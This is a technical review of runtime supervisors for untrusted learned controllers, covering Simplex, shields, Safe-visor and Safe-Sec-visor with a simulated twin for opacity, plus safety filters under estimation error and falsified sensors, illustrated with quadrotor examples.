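Even if a plant can be controlled without revealing its secret starting state, an unverified controller may issue commands that reveal it. A sandbox can block such commands by checking each one against the barrier functions. Engineers have used sandboxes for safety for more than twenty years, and much of their design also applies to protecting secrecy.

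### Simplex, shields and Safe-visor

Lui Sha published the basic idea, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They allow the fast program to reorder the list but not to add, change or delete items, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

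Commands to a plant are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the command would leave the plant in a state that a simple, proven controller can handle, and lets it through if so. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states where the simpler one can take over.

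Finding that range is the hard part. Yang, Islam and colleagues (2017) used barrier certificates to find it, which made Simplex similar to the sandboxes discussed here.

Computer scientists developed a similar device, called a shield, for systems with finitely many states. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review by several of the shield's inventors, shields were first meant for reactive systems, which respond continually to their surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, applied them to controllers that learn by trial and error.

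To build a shield, a program treats the environment as an opponent. It starts with a list of unsafe states and adds every state from which the opponent can force the system into a listed state, whatever the controller does. It repeats this until no more states can be added. The shield then allows only actions certain to keep the system off the list. In one demonstration in the review, a delivery drone learned its route on a grid while a second drone tried to collide with it. The shielded drone never crashed, even during training, and learned much faster than an unshielded one.

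Shields should also interfere as little as possible. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes the ideal as overriding the controller only if the system would otherwise be sure to violate its requirement. A shield for a finite system can come close to this ideal because it classifies every state exactly. For continuous plants, designers usually have to use a simpler set of recoverable states, so the supervisor also rejects some harmless commands.

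*Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* introduced Safe-visor in 2019. Its fallback controller only keeps the plant out of danger and leaves the task to the untrusted controller, whereas in Simplex both controllers can carry out the task, as on the Boeing 777. This limited role makes Safe-visor's fallback much easier to design, but the task stops making progress whenever the fallback takes over.

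In plants with random disturbances, for which Safe-visor was designed, small risks can add up. In an example from the review of shields, the controller can take a risky action at most once in four steps without exceeding the permitted total risk. If a shield allows the action whenever the controller could still act safely afterwards, it will allow the action at every step, and the total can exceed the limit. This problem does not arise without randomness, because each command either keeps the plant in the invariant set or does not.

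### Adding a secret

In December 2023, Zhong and colleagues presented an extension of Safe-visor that they call Safe-Sec-visor. It protects both safety and initial-state opacity, for plants without random disturbances. The learned controller proposes commands, and three components deal with them:

- The safety monitor rejects a command if the plant's next state would be outside the invariant set S, where the barrier function B is at most zero.
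- The security monitor rejects a command if the twin would have no reply that keeps the pair of states in S_O, where the augmented barrier function B_O is at most zero.
- The fallback controller supplies a command after either kind of rejection.

The twin exists only inside the supervisor, which simulates it alongside the real flight.

The supervisor reads the drone's full state at every step and keeps the secret starting state in memory. Only the outside observer lacks this information. The operator therefore has to protect the supervisor's memory like any other confidential data.

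### One time step

Before the flight, the supervisor chooses a starting state for the twin. In the drone example, secret starts lie between 0 and 0.5 m on the x-axis and between −0.3 and 0.3 m on the y-axis, with speeds of up to 0.85 m/s along each axis. Non-secret starts are at rest, between −0.5 and 0 m on the x-axis and within 0.05 m of zero on the y-axis. Zhong and colleagues start the twin in a non-secret state within about a centimetre of the origin. Every secret start is less than 0.6 m from every such point, and the observation precision δ is 2 m, so the first output does not reveal the secret.

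At each step, the supervisor then does the following:

1. It reads the state x and the network's proposed command u.
2. It computes the next state f(x, u). If B is positive there, it rejects the command and goes to operation 5.
3. It searches for a command û for the twin, within the drone's input limits, such that B_O(f(x, u), f(x̂, û)) ≤ 0. If there are several, it picks the one that brings the twin's next output closest to the drone's.
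4. If it finds one, it accepts the network's command. The drone carries out u, and the twin moves to f(x̂, û).
5. If the supervisor has rejected the command or found no reply, the drone carries out the fallback command. A second formula, also computed in advance, gives the twin's command.

For the drone, û consists of only two accelerations, so the search in operation 3 is a small optimisation problem. The guarantee holds with any û that satisfies the inequality. Choosing the closest one keeps the twin near the drone.

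For example, suppose the drone starts at 0.5 m on the x-axis, moving right at 0.85 m/s, while its twin starts at rest at −0.01 m. The network outputs full thrust to the right, 2 m/s². The twin's best response is also full thrust, but this only stops the difference in speed from growing. The drone stays 0.85 m/s faster, so the gap widens by 8.5 cm at every step.

On each axis, the augmented barrier function limits the gap to about 1.41 m. If the network keeps commanding full thrust, the gap is 1.19 m after eight steps and 1.275 m after nine. After nine steps, the gap would go on to exceed the limit even if the drone switched to its fallback, because the twin would fall about another 0.17 m behind before it matched the drone's speed. The security monitor therefore has to reject the ninth command at the latest. The safety monitor would accept that command, since the drone would be only about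 2 m from the centre and flying at 2.65 m/s.

Now suppose instead that the supervisor rejects the very first command. On each axis, with p and v for the drone's position and velocity and p̂ and v̂ for the twin's, the fallback command and the twin's reply are

u = −0.0004 p − 0.0379 v

û = 1.510 p + 0.817 v − 1.511 p̂ − 0.908 v̂

The drone brakes at only 0.03 m/s², while the twin accelerates at 1.46 m/s². The gap still grows from 0.51 m to about 0.76 m over the first six steps, because the twin needs time to pick up speed, and then the twin catches up.

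The algorithm multiplies the printed gain matrices by the inverse of another matrix before using them, but the printed numbers work only without this multiplication, as in the two formulas above. Zhong and colleagues probably printed the final gains under the symbols for the intermediate ones.

### Why the guarantee holds for any learned controller

The proof follows the previous section's step-by-step argument, with one case for each of the supervisor's decisions. If the supervisor accepts the network's command, it has just checked that the command keeps the drone in S and the pair in S_O. If it rejects the command, the designer has already proved that the fallback keeps the drone in S and the two formulas together keep the pair in S_O. The designer has also checked that both formulas respect the input limits throughout these sets.

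This argument holds however the network chooses its commands, even if the network is badly trained or an attacker has tampered with it. A human pilot could also take the network's place, just as a person could replace the fast program in Sha's sorting example.

For the supervisor to work, Sha writes, faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple part, and the simple part must run on time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) shows one way to meet these conditions. It uses a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into separate virtual machines, to run the neural networks in one domain and the safety-critical functions in another. Without this isolation, a faulty network might disable the supervisor, but the isolation does not hide a drone's starting point from someone watching it fly.

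The printed algorithm also fails to handle flights from non-secret starts, because it begins by looking for a twin in a set that contains partners only for secret starts. The simplest remedy is to switch off the security monitor on those flights, since opacity does not require them to have a twin. The network would then fly more freely from non-secret starts than from secret ones, which could help an observer who knows about the sandbox infer whether a start was secret.

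### The drone experiment

The simulated quadrotor is the drone from the first section, with the same safety limits of 100 m and 3 m/s on each axis. It must follow a series of changing targets.

Zhong and colleagues trained the network with DDPG, a reinforcement-learning method for continuous commands. The network receives the target and the drone's positions and velocities, and outputs a position and a velocity to aim for. A conventional controller turns these into accelerations. The supervisor checks only the accelerations, so it treats the network and the conventional controller as a single untrusted unit.

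To compute the augmented barrier function, they first had to express "at most 2 m apart" in a form that the solver accepts. The points within 2 m of the drone form a circle, but the method needs a region with straight sides. They chose a square, given by

0.711 · |pₓ − p̂ₓ| ≤ 1 and 0.711 · |p_y − p̂_y| ≤ 1

Each gap can therefore be at most 1/0.711 ≈ 1.406 m. The corners of the square are √2 times as far away, at 1.989 m, so the whole square fits inside the circle with about a centimetre to spare. However, the supervisor has to treat some harmless pairs as forbidden. For example, a twin 1.9 m directly to the left of the drone would be close enough to fool the observer, but it is outside the square.

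The paper gives the four sides of the square as vectors b₁ to b₄, but prints b₄ as −b₁, which is already b₃. b₄ should almost certainly be −b₂, because otherwise the region has no limit on one side. The misprint does not affect the result. The set S_O is an ellipsoid centred on zero, so if it stays within the limit on one side, it also stays within the limit on the opposite side.

They then drew 300 random starting states from the secret set and simulated each flight for 600 steps, or one minute, with and without the sandbox.

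| | With the sandbox | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flights that stayed safe | 100% | 0% |
| Flights reported as keeping the secret | 100% | 71.66% |
| Network commands that reached the drone | 30.78% | 100% |

Without the sandbox, all 300 flights broke a safety limit, and 85 of them (about 28%) revealed that the drone had started in the secret region. With the sandbox, no flight did either, because the supervisor rejected more than two thirds of the network's commands.

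### Finding leaks in recorded flights

To count the leaks, Zhong and colleagues used reachable sets. For each step k, they computed a set P(k) that contains every state a drone could be in after k steps if it began at a non-secret start close enough to a secret one. A flight reveals its secret if, at some step,

the distance from h(x(k)) to the nearest output of P(k) is greater than δ

No drone from a non-secret start could then have produced what the observer saw. This remains true if P(k) is an over-approximation.

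Zhong and colleagues plot one flight that leaks at step 18. A simple calculation gives the same step. If the secret drone starts at 0.5 m, already moving at 0.85 m/s, and leaves at full thrust along one axis, the nearest non-secret drone, which starts at rest and also uses full thrust, is 0.5 + 0.085k metres behind after k steps, or 1.945 m at step 17 and 2.03 m at step 18. The observer can then infer that the drone had a head start. If the same drone had left more gently, a non-secret drone could have caught up and the flight would have passed the test.

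A flight can pass the test and still reveal its starting state, because reachable sets do not show which states belong to the same run and over-approximation can hide a leak. So at least 28.34% of flights reveal their starting state, and the table's 71.66% is the share for which the test found no leak.

A better test is available for this drone because its equations are linear and the sets of non-secret starts and permitted accelerations are convex, meaning that they contain the line segment between any two of their points. Searching for a complete twin run is therefore a convex optimisation problem, with about 1,200 unknown accelerations for a one-minute flight. A solver could determine whether a twin exists for nearly all of the 215 remaining flights, except those so close to the limit that rounding matters.

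The sandboxed flights don't need such a search, because the supervisor has already produced a twin for each one. An auditor with the log can check that the twin started in a non-secret state, obeyed the drone's equations and input limits, and stayed within 2 m at every step. These checks are a direct proof for the recorded flight, but the auditor must be allowed to know the secret.

### Why so few commands get through

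An acceptance rate of 30.78% might suggest that the network was nearly always about to crash or reveal its secret. Much of the caution, however, seems to come from the barrier function. Recomputed from the printed matrix, it is the sum of one expression for each axis,

0.0001157 p² + 0.002686 p v + 0.1317 v²

minus 1. The supervisor accepts a state only if the two expressions add up to at most 1.

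If a drone flies outwards along one axis at 2 m/s and is at rest in the middle of the other, the sum is about 0.99 at 44 m from the centre and slightly more than 1 at 45 m. The supervisor therefore does not let the drone fly outwards at this speed beyond roughly 45 m, although it could brake to a standstill within 1 m and so could safely continue to about 99 m. Even a stationary drone must be within 93 m of the centre. The drone also cannot reach the corners of the permitted area, because that area is a 200-metre square and the positions in S form a circle inside it with a radius of 99 m.

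The fallback controller explains some of this. At 45 m and 2 m/s, it brakes at about 0.09 m/s², less than a twentieth of the drone's maximum. It needs roughly 35 seconds and 30 m to stop the drone, and S has to leave room for that. With a fallback that brakes harder and a set with a less restrictive shape, the supervisor could accept many more commands. Zhong and colleagues mention that the sets could be enlarged with the iterative search their companion paper uses for the car.

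The paper does not report how many rejections came from each monitor, so it is unclear how much keeping the starting state secret adds to the rejections. A third set of simulations with only the safety monitor switched on would have shown this.

### How strong the evidence is

The theorem is stronger evidence than the 300 successful flights because it covers every secret start and every possible network, while the flights cover a single network. The flights mainly test the software. However, the theorem applies to the drone only if the computed barrier functions are valid, and a reader cannot confirm this from the paper. The paper rounds the entries of the matrix for the pairs to the nearest 100, but the combination of entries that limits the gap between drone and twin has to be less than 2. To audit the secrecy result, a reader would need to obtain the original numbers or compute new ones.

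The comparison with flights without the sandbox is also weak, because the network is a poor controller. It broke the safety limits in every one of those flights, and Zhong and colleagues say they used it only for demonstration. The experiment shows that the sandbox can restrain such a network, but not how much performance a good network would lose. The drone may have followed its targets badly, since the fallback ignores them and was in control for more than two thirds of the time, but Zhong and colleagues report no measure of this.

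The most serious limitation for a real drone is that the theorem assumes an exact model, with no wind, delay or measurement error. At 45 m and 2 m/s, a steady outward push of 0.1 m/s², about one per cent of gravity, would cancel the fallback's braking. The drone could then leave S, and the proof would no longer apply. Wind can also break the secrecy guarantee by pushing the drone away from a twin that exists only in the supervisor's calculations.

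Some sandboxes that enforce only safety can work with less exact knowledge. Safe-visor handles random disturbances. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) learns the plant's behaviour from data instead of requiring a model, tracks the uncertainty in what it has learned, and gives a probabilistic guarantee. Nobody seems to have combined either approach with a twin.

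### Later work

As of December 2026, Safe-Sec-visor appears to be the only sandbox that guarantees both safety and secrecy for an unverified controller. The project's page, *Safe-sec-visor Architecture for Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists papers from 2019 to 2023. It mentions both enforcing rules described by an automaton and protecting a secret, but these abilities come from different papers. The 2023 sandbox handles only a fixed unsafe set and initial-state opacity. Zhong and colleagues leave richer safety rules and other kinds of secrecy to future work.

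Newer methods for hiding a system's behaviour mostly build secrecy into the controller itself. Shi and colleagues measure secrecy by conditional entropy and train a controller to keep an observer as uncertain as possible while still performing its task. This needs no supervisor, but the secrecy holds only for that controller, so an operator who replaces it has to train again.

In discrete systems, designers can also change what the observer receives. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) cites work on edit functions, which alter the outputs, and on masks, which hide some of them. These methods suit messages on a network but are little help to a drone in plain view, because the observer sees its position directly.

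The closest recent work on continuous motion is about hiding where a vehicle is going. In *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation*, Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2026) consider an observer who keeps updating the probability of each possible goal. A stable controller brings the vehicle steadily closer to its goal, which makes the observer increasingly certain of that goal. They therefore treat the observer's beliefs, along with the vehicle's position, as part of the state to be controlled. Their vehicle is simpler than the drone because its controller sets the velocity directly, but their model includes a bounded disturbance.

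## Building a supervisor that cannot see the whole state

The supervisor in the drone experiment reads the drone's exact state at every step. A real drone has to estimate its state from satellite signals, cameras and motion sensors. A supervisor that relies on a wrong estimate may accept a command that would be safe in the estimated state but is dangerous in the real one.

Suppose a drone must not fly more than 10 m east of its base, and its estimated position may be wrong by up to 0.5 m. If the supervisor stops the drone only when the estimate reaches 10 m, the drone may already be at 10.5 m. To keep the drone within the limit, the supervisor has to stop it when the estimate reaches 9.5 m.

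### Requiring the condition for every possible state

Many recent supervisors are safety filters. A filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one, instead of rejecting it and handing over to a fallback controller. The papers on filters reverse the sign of the barrier function and use h = −B, which is positive inside the invariant set and serves as a safety margin.

When the filter knows the state x, it requires the command u to satisfy

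a(x) + b(x)·u ≥ 0

in the notation of Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. The term b(x)·u is the rate at which the command changes the margin. The term a(x) is the rate at which the margin changes without any command, plus an allowance that grows with the margin. The drone may therefore approach a limit, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

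If the filter has only an estimate and an error bound, it can require the same condition for every state s that the bound allows:

a(s) + b(s)·u ≥ 0 for every possible state s

In the example, the command u is the drone's eastward velocity, the margin is 10 − x, and the allowance is twice the margin. With an exact position, the condition is u ≤ 2(10 − x). With an estimate x̂, the worst possible state is x̂ + 0.5, so the condition becomes u ≤ 2(9.5 − x̂). At an estimated 9 m, the filter permits at most 1 m/s instead of 2 m/s. At an estimated 9.7 m, the drone has to fly west at 0.4 m/s or more.

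Errors in the speed estimate also require extra room if the drone cannot change its velocity instantly. If the estimated speed is 3 m/s but the true speed could be 3.25 m/s, the supervisor has to allow a stopping distance of 2.64 m instead of 2.25 m, plus the 0.5 m for position error.

The supervisor may not need the whole state. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) shows that, for linear systems, a filter only has to estimate the quantities in its barrier condition, with a one-sided error bound. In the example, the filter must not underestimate how far east the drone is. An overestimate is safe, though it stops the drone early.

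Requiring a condition to hold in every possible state could also help keep a secret, although the filters discussed here enforce only safety. The supervisor simulates the twin run, so it knows the twin's position exactly. If the observation precision is 2 m and the drone may be up to 0.5 m from its estimated position, a twin within 1.5 m of the estimate is always within 2 m of the drone. As before, the twin would need a reply to every permitted command, but the reply would now have to keep it within 1.5 m of the estimate.

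### Adding a correction without an error bound

Sometimes nobody can give a reliable error bound. For this case, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a filter that checks the condition only at the estimate but demands a surplus:

a(x̂) + b(x̂)·u ≥ γ₁‖b(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖b(x̂)‖²

The designer chooses the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂. Other formulas for the surplus also work, but this is their main example.

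A wrong estimate has the same effect as a wrong command. If the command differs by at most d from the one the filter would have given for the true state, the margin's rate of change is worse by at most ‖b‖d. If d is at most γ₁, the γ₁ term covers this loss and the drone stays within the original limit. If d is larger, the squared term keeps the shortfall to at most (d − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), so the drone may cross the limit, but only by a bounded distance.

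In the example, ‖b‖ is 1. If γ₁ and γ₂ are both 0.5, the condition is u ≤ 2(10 − x̂) − 1, or u ≤ 2(9.5 − x̂), the same condition as for a known error bound of 0.5 m. If the error is 0.8 m, the drone can reach 10.3 m. The designer can therefore build the filter without an error bound, but an inspector still needs one to find out whether the drone will stop at 10 m or 10.3 m.

Large values of γ₁ and γ₂ are not always better. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot that had to stay in a corridor while its controller tried to follow a winding path that was partly outside. With an error of 0.1, the ordinary filter let the robot leave the corridor. With γ₁ and γ₂ both set to 2, the robot stayed close to the middle and barely followed the path. Very large values can even reduce the error the filter tolerates, because small changes in the estimate then cause sharp changes in the filter's commands.

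Any ordinary barrier function provably also works with the added surplus, provided that the commands have no limits. A real drone has limited thrust, so the designer has to check that it can still meet the stricter condition. An older method, the measurement-robust barrier function, subtracts a correction based on a known error bound. If the error is large, such a function may not exist even where an ordinary barrier function does.

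### Getting round an obstacle

A round obstacle is harder to handle than a straight limit, because the safe direction depends on where the drone is. Suppose a drone is flying straight at a pole and might be slightly to the left or right of the pole's centre. It should steer towards whichever side it is already on. A filter that must use one command for both cases can only slow the drone down, so the drone may hover in front of the pole without ever going around it.

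Rober and colleagues suggest a compromise. Their filter takes the worst value of a over all possible states but evaluates b only at the estimate:

minₛ a(s) + b(x̂)·u ≥ 0

The drone then steers to the side that the estimate favours. This alone does not guarantee safety, because b may be different in the true state. Once the filter has chosen a command, it can calculate the largest loss that this difference could cause:

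G(u) = b(x̂)·u − minₛ b(s)·u

If the left-hand side of the filter's condition is at least G(u), the command satisfies the barrier condition in every possible state. Otherwise the command may still be safe, but this test does not prove it. For a straight limit like the one at 10 m, b is the same everywhere, so G(u) is zero and the test always succeeds.

In a second version, a neural network replaces the search for the worst value of a. The network was first trained to imitate the search and then adjusted in simulated runs to make it less cautious. This version is faster but has no guarantee.

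They compared these filters with older ones on a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, which had to fly past an obstacle of radius 0.25 m. They ran 1,000 flights with each filter at each error level. In their simpler test, with a vehicle moving in two dimensions, the error level is the largest position error in metres.

| Filter | Collisions at error level 0.1 | Collisions at error level 0.3 | Computing time per step |
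|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trusts the estimate | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Condition for every possible state | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Added surplus, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 0% | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Added surplus, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
| Compromise with worst-case search | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Compromise with neural network | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The filter that requires the condition for every possible state had no collisions, but 3% of its flights at the lower error level and 2% at the higher one did not reach the goal in time. The collisions with an added surplus are consistent with the theorem of Nanayakkara and colleagues, which allows the drone to cross the limit when the error is large, and here the error could be larger than the obstacle's radius. The compromise filters did best, but 1,000 random flights without a collision show only that the collision rate is probably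 below about 0.3% under the test conditions.

Rober and colleagues also tested the neural version on a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. It avoided both obstacles in all ten trials with the neural filter and in seven out of ten with an ordinary filter. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if three collisions fell at random among twenty trials, all three would happen with the same filter about one time in five.

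The neural version also puts an unproven network inside the supervisor, which is a problem in principle. The version with the worst-case search suits a sandbox better, provided that the supervisor calculates G(u) at every step and has a safe response when the proof fails.

### Shields that track the possible states

In a system with finitely many states, a shield can keep a list of every state the system might be in. After action a and observation z, the list B becomes

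B′ = all states s′ that a can reach from some state in B and that can produce z

The shield permits an action only if every list that could result is one from which the system can still avoid the unsafe states.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of numbered cells, with a wall to the left of cell 1 and a trap in cell 6. Each command moves it one or two cells, and it cannot recognise any cell except the trap. It starts in cell 1 or 2. After one move to the right, it may be in cell 2, 3 or 4. A second move to the right could take it to cell 6, so the shield blocks that move. If the robot instead moves left first, away from its goal, the wall stops it in cell 1 and the list shrinks to that cell. It can then safely move right twice, ending in cell 3, 4 or 5.

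*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) showed how to compute large collections of safe lists. Carr, Junges and colleagues then combined such shields with deep reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022; conference version 2023). They point out that a shield that only avoids unsafe states may eventually block every action, so their shields also keep the system out of states from which it could not reach its goal.

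The number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the number of states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides the system into regions, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. At every step, each shield checks the possible states in its own region, and the system may take only the actions that all the shields permit.

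For a grid with 257 states, using regional shields instead of a single shield reduced the computation time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. For a grid with 401 states, computing the regional shields took 1,605 seconds, while computing a single shield exceeded the 100,000-second limit. The paper reports that regional shields can handle problems a hundred times larger, but the sizes it lists are 49,235 states with regional shields and 10,368 with a single shield, a factor of about five. It lists no total for one larger example.

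In the learning experiments, controllers without a shield violated safety 3,153 times on average during training and 1,023 times afterwards. Controllers with either kind of shield had no violations. After training, they also reached their goals in 95% of runs, compared with 40% for controllers without a shield. However, the theorem about combining regional shields proves only that no permitted action leads to an unsafe state, not that at least one permitted action remains. If one shield permits only "left" and another only "right", the robot cannot move.

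### When sensors may be falsified

Falsified measurements can cause an ordinary filter to let the plant leave its safe region. A secure safety filter computes which states are plausible if at most s sensors give false measurements.

*Secure Safety Filter*, the 2025 drone study, does this in five operations:

1. Choose a group of sensors that might all be honest, leaving out s of them. With eight measurements and one possibly false, there are eight such groups.
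2. Find the past state that best fits the group's recent readings, given the commands since then.
3. Discard the group if even the best fit requires more noise than an honest sensor can have.
4. Use the plant's equations and the known commands to calculate the present state from the past one.
5. Repeat this for every group, then find the command closest to the proposed one that is safe for all the resulting states.

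For a linear plant with equations x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), the condition in the last operation is

h(Ax + Bu) ≥ (1 − r) h(x) for every plausible state x

where r, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that the drone may use up in one step. The filter also adds a margin for sensor noise.

The researchers tested this on a real quadrotor that had to stay in a square of 6 by 6 metres. Along each of two axes, the filter received two measurements of position and two of velocity, and one of these eight measurements was false. The model used time steps of 0.05 seconds. The quadrotor left the square in three of four tests with an ordinary filter, but with the secure filter it returned to the square and stayed there each time.

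In one test, the false reading put the drone 1.5 m too far to the right. The true and false positions were both consistent with the velocity readings, so the filter had to keep both inside the square, which limited the real drone to about 1.5 m right of the centre instead of 3 m. The paper reports that the drone became cautious on that side. By contrast, a position reading that stays fixed while the velocity readings show movement can fail the noise test, in which case the filter ignores it.

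The test was easier than a flight with independent sensors. The drone carried two flight controllers, each with its own satellite receiver, but in the reported flights the second set of readings was a copy of the first. The two sets therefore agreed exactly, except for the falsified reading.

The guarantee depends on the number of spare sensors. Tan and colleagues prove that, for nonlinear systems with 2s spare sensors, which are enough to identify the true state, the filter always finds a safe command. They assume exact sensors and a valid barrier function without input limits. With only s spare sensors, which may leave several plausible states, they also have to assume that a safe command exists at every step.

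A simulated wheeled vehicle had five sensors, two of which gave false readings. Any three sensors were enough to determine its state, except when it stood still or moved parallel to an axis. The filter used steps of 0.01 seconds and about a quarter of a second of past readings. It kept the vehicle in its permitted band and intervened only near the edge. A vehicle whose state can be determined from any three correct sensors would need seven sensors in total to have the stronger guarantee when two are false.

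Checking every group becomes slow when there are many sensors. With 11 sensors, 5 of which may give false readings, there are 462 groups. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by splitting a linear system into independent parts. Each sensor that can observe a part votes for a value, and the filter keeps every value with enough votes. In the paper's example with 11 sensors, nine could observe each part and a value needed four votes, so the filter kept at most two values per part.

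A filter that uses the exact list of possible states still has to try the combinations, up to 2²⁰ or about a million for a system with 20 parts. The paper's faster filter adds up the worst value still possible for each part, which means checking at most 40 values. Those worst values may never occur together in a real state, so the filter is more cautious than necessary. In a simulation with four state variables, it kept the system safe but further from the limits than the exact filters did. This version does not yet allow for noise in the uncorrupted sensors.

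### When no command is safe

Suppose a drone has two navigation units, at most one of which is wrong. It must stay within 10 m east or west of its base, and its maximum acceleration is 2 m/s². One unit puts it 9 m east of the base, flying east at 2 m/s. The other puts it 9 m west, flying west at 2 m/s. In either case, the drone needs exactly 1 m to stop. The only safe command is full thrust west if the first unit is right, and full thrust east if the second is. No command is safe in both cases, so the set of permitted commands is empty.

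Acting earlier would not have solved this. Any command changes both possible velocities by the same amount, so they always differ by 4 m/s and the two possible positions move apart by 4 m every second. The permitted stretch is 20 m long, so at least one position must be outside it within about five seconds of the two coinciding.

In *Secure Safety Filter*, whenever the filter found no safe command, it sent the drone a zero-velocity command. The drone's autopilot did the braking, so this command could stop the drone whatever its true position. This works only if the autopilot has correct measurements of its own, as it did in the tests, where only the data sent to the filter were false. An aeroplane that must keep moving to stay in the air cannot use this fallback.

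Ordinary errors can also leave no safe command. If a drone's position may be wrong by 3 m in either direction, no filter can ensure that it stays in a corridor 5 m wide. Van Wijk and colleagues handle bounded errors by shrinking the set in which the estimate may lie. They prove that at least one safe controller exists within the shrunken set, even with limits on the commands. The designer can then check before the flight whether the drone has enough room.

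For discrete systems, Scarbro and Mangal's probability threshold leaves more actions available but gives up the guarantee for every possible state. Their exact calculations were also too slow for the largest test systems, and the faster sampling-based version has no such guarantee.

A milder symptom is a filter that intervenes constantly. Suppose the learned controller commands eastward flight while the position estimate jumps between 9.3 and 9.7 m. With the 9.5 m limit from the first example, the filter switches between allowing 0.4 m/s east and forcing 0.4 m/s west. Van Wijk and colleagues reduced this chattering by leaving extra room for the estimator's sudden corrections.

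If the filter also intervenes far from any limit, the error bound or the added surplus may be too large, or the learned controller may have been trained without a filter. Carr and colleagues found that controllers trained behind a shield can learn to imitate it, which let the researchers gradually switch the shield off. An operator who needs a guarantee has to leave the shield on, but a controller trained this way should need less correction.

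## When the outside observer knows how the controller works

The secrecy proofs so far accept any physically possible twin. Zhong and colleagues justify this by assuming that the outside observer "lacks knowledge of the controller". That assumption may be reasonable for a one-off machine, but it is harder to believe for a mass-produced delivery drone, because an observer can buy one and watch how it flies.

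Suppose a drone starts at either −0.5 m or 0.5 m on a line, and only the start at 0.5 m is secret. Charging pads sit at −10 m and 10 m. The drone moves 1 m per step, and the observer cannot distinguish positions up to 1 m apart. The controller always flies to the nearer pad, so a drone from the secret start flies right. An observer who knows only the plant cannot rule out a start at −0.5 m, because a drone that flew right from there would stay 1 m behind and look the same. An observer who also knows the controller can rule it out, because a drone from −0.5 m would have flown left. After one step, the two possible positions are 3 m apart, so this observer can tell that the drone started at 0.5 m.

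Knowing the controller does not always help the observer. If the controller sends every drone to the right-hand pad, flights from both starts stay 1 m apart and the controller itself produces the twin. To protect a secret from an observer who knows the controller, the designer must therefore show that every secret run has a twin that the same controller could produce.

The sandbox for the quadrotor does not show this. The supervisor picks commands that keep the twin near the drone, and the network might never give those commands. An observer who has copies of the network and the supervisor and knows the targets could simulate flights from the harmless starts. These starts are all at rest in a small strip, so a modest number of simulations would cover them closely. If no simulated flight resembles the real one, the start was almost certainly secret. If the observer does not know the targets,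 more twins remain possible.

The supervisor could instead run the network from a harmless start as well and try to keep the two flights close together. But whether this works would depend on the network, so the operator would have to repeat the analysis after each retraining. The observer also simulates the supervisor's rejections, so a new rule for rejecting commands would change the harmless flights too, and might remove the twins it was meant to preserve.

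### Twins that break the safety rules

An observer who knows nothing about the network may still rule out any twin that breaks the safety limits, which for the quadrotor are 100 m and 3 m/s on each axis. The sandbox's optimisation does not require the twin to stay within these limits. Zhong and colleagues do not discuss this possible gap, so readers have to infer from the printed sets whether it matters for the quadrotor.

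If a drone starts near the centre, its twin stays within the position limit. The bounds alone do not show this, because the invariant set S extends to 99.0 m and the twin can be up to 1.41 m from the drone on each axis, which would put the twin at 100.4 m. But in every state in S beyond 93 m, the drone is already flying inwards. To reach such a state from near the centre, it would have to fly outwards past 93 m, which would take it out of S. The drone therefore stays within 93 m, and its twin within 94.4 m.

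The speed limit is less certain to hold. The supervisor lets the drone fly at about 2.7 m/s near the centre, and a twin that has fallen behind must fly faster than the drone to catch up. Suppose the fallback takes over when the drone is at the centre, flying at 2.7 m/s along one axis, with its twin 0.8 m behind at the same speed. According to the printed formulas, the twin exceeds 3 m/s after four steps and reaches about 3.17 m/s after nine. This can happen only if S_O contains that pair of states, and the paper rounds the matrix too coarsely to check whether it does.

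Even then, the observer would have ruled out only one twin. Another twin that copied the drone's gentle braking would stay 0.8 m behind and obey both limits, so the secret would still be safe. But the supervisor could no longer use its own twin to prove this.

A designer could close the gap by adding the condition B(f(x̂, û)) ≤ 0, which keeps the twin in S. They would then have to prove again that the twin always has a reply, and the supervisor might reject more commands. An auditor checking a recorded flight can simply add the position and speed limits to the search for a twin, and the search remains a convex optimisation problem.

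### What a rejection can reveal

Within S, the fallback never commands more than about 0.1 m/s² on either axis, while the network can command 2 m/s². If two drones start side by side at the same speed, one at full thrust along an axis and the other under the fallback, they are 2 m apart after about a second and a half. An observer who knows the sandbox might therefore recognise a long period of fallback control from the drone's motion. The observer might also learn of each rejection by listening to the supervisor's radio link, if the supervisor is on the ground.

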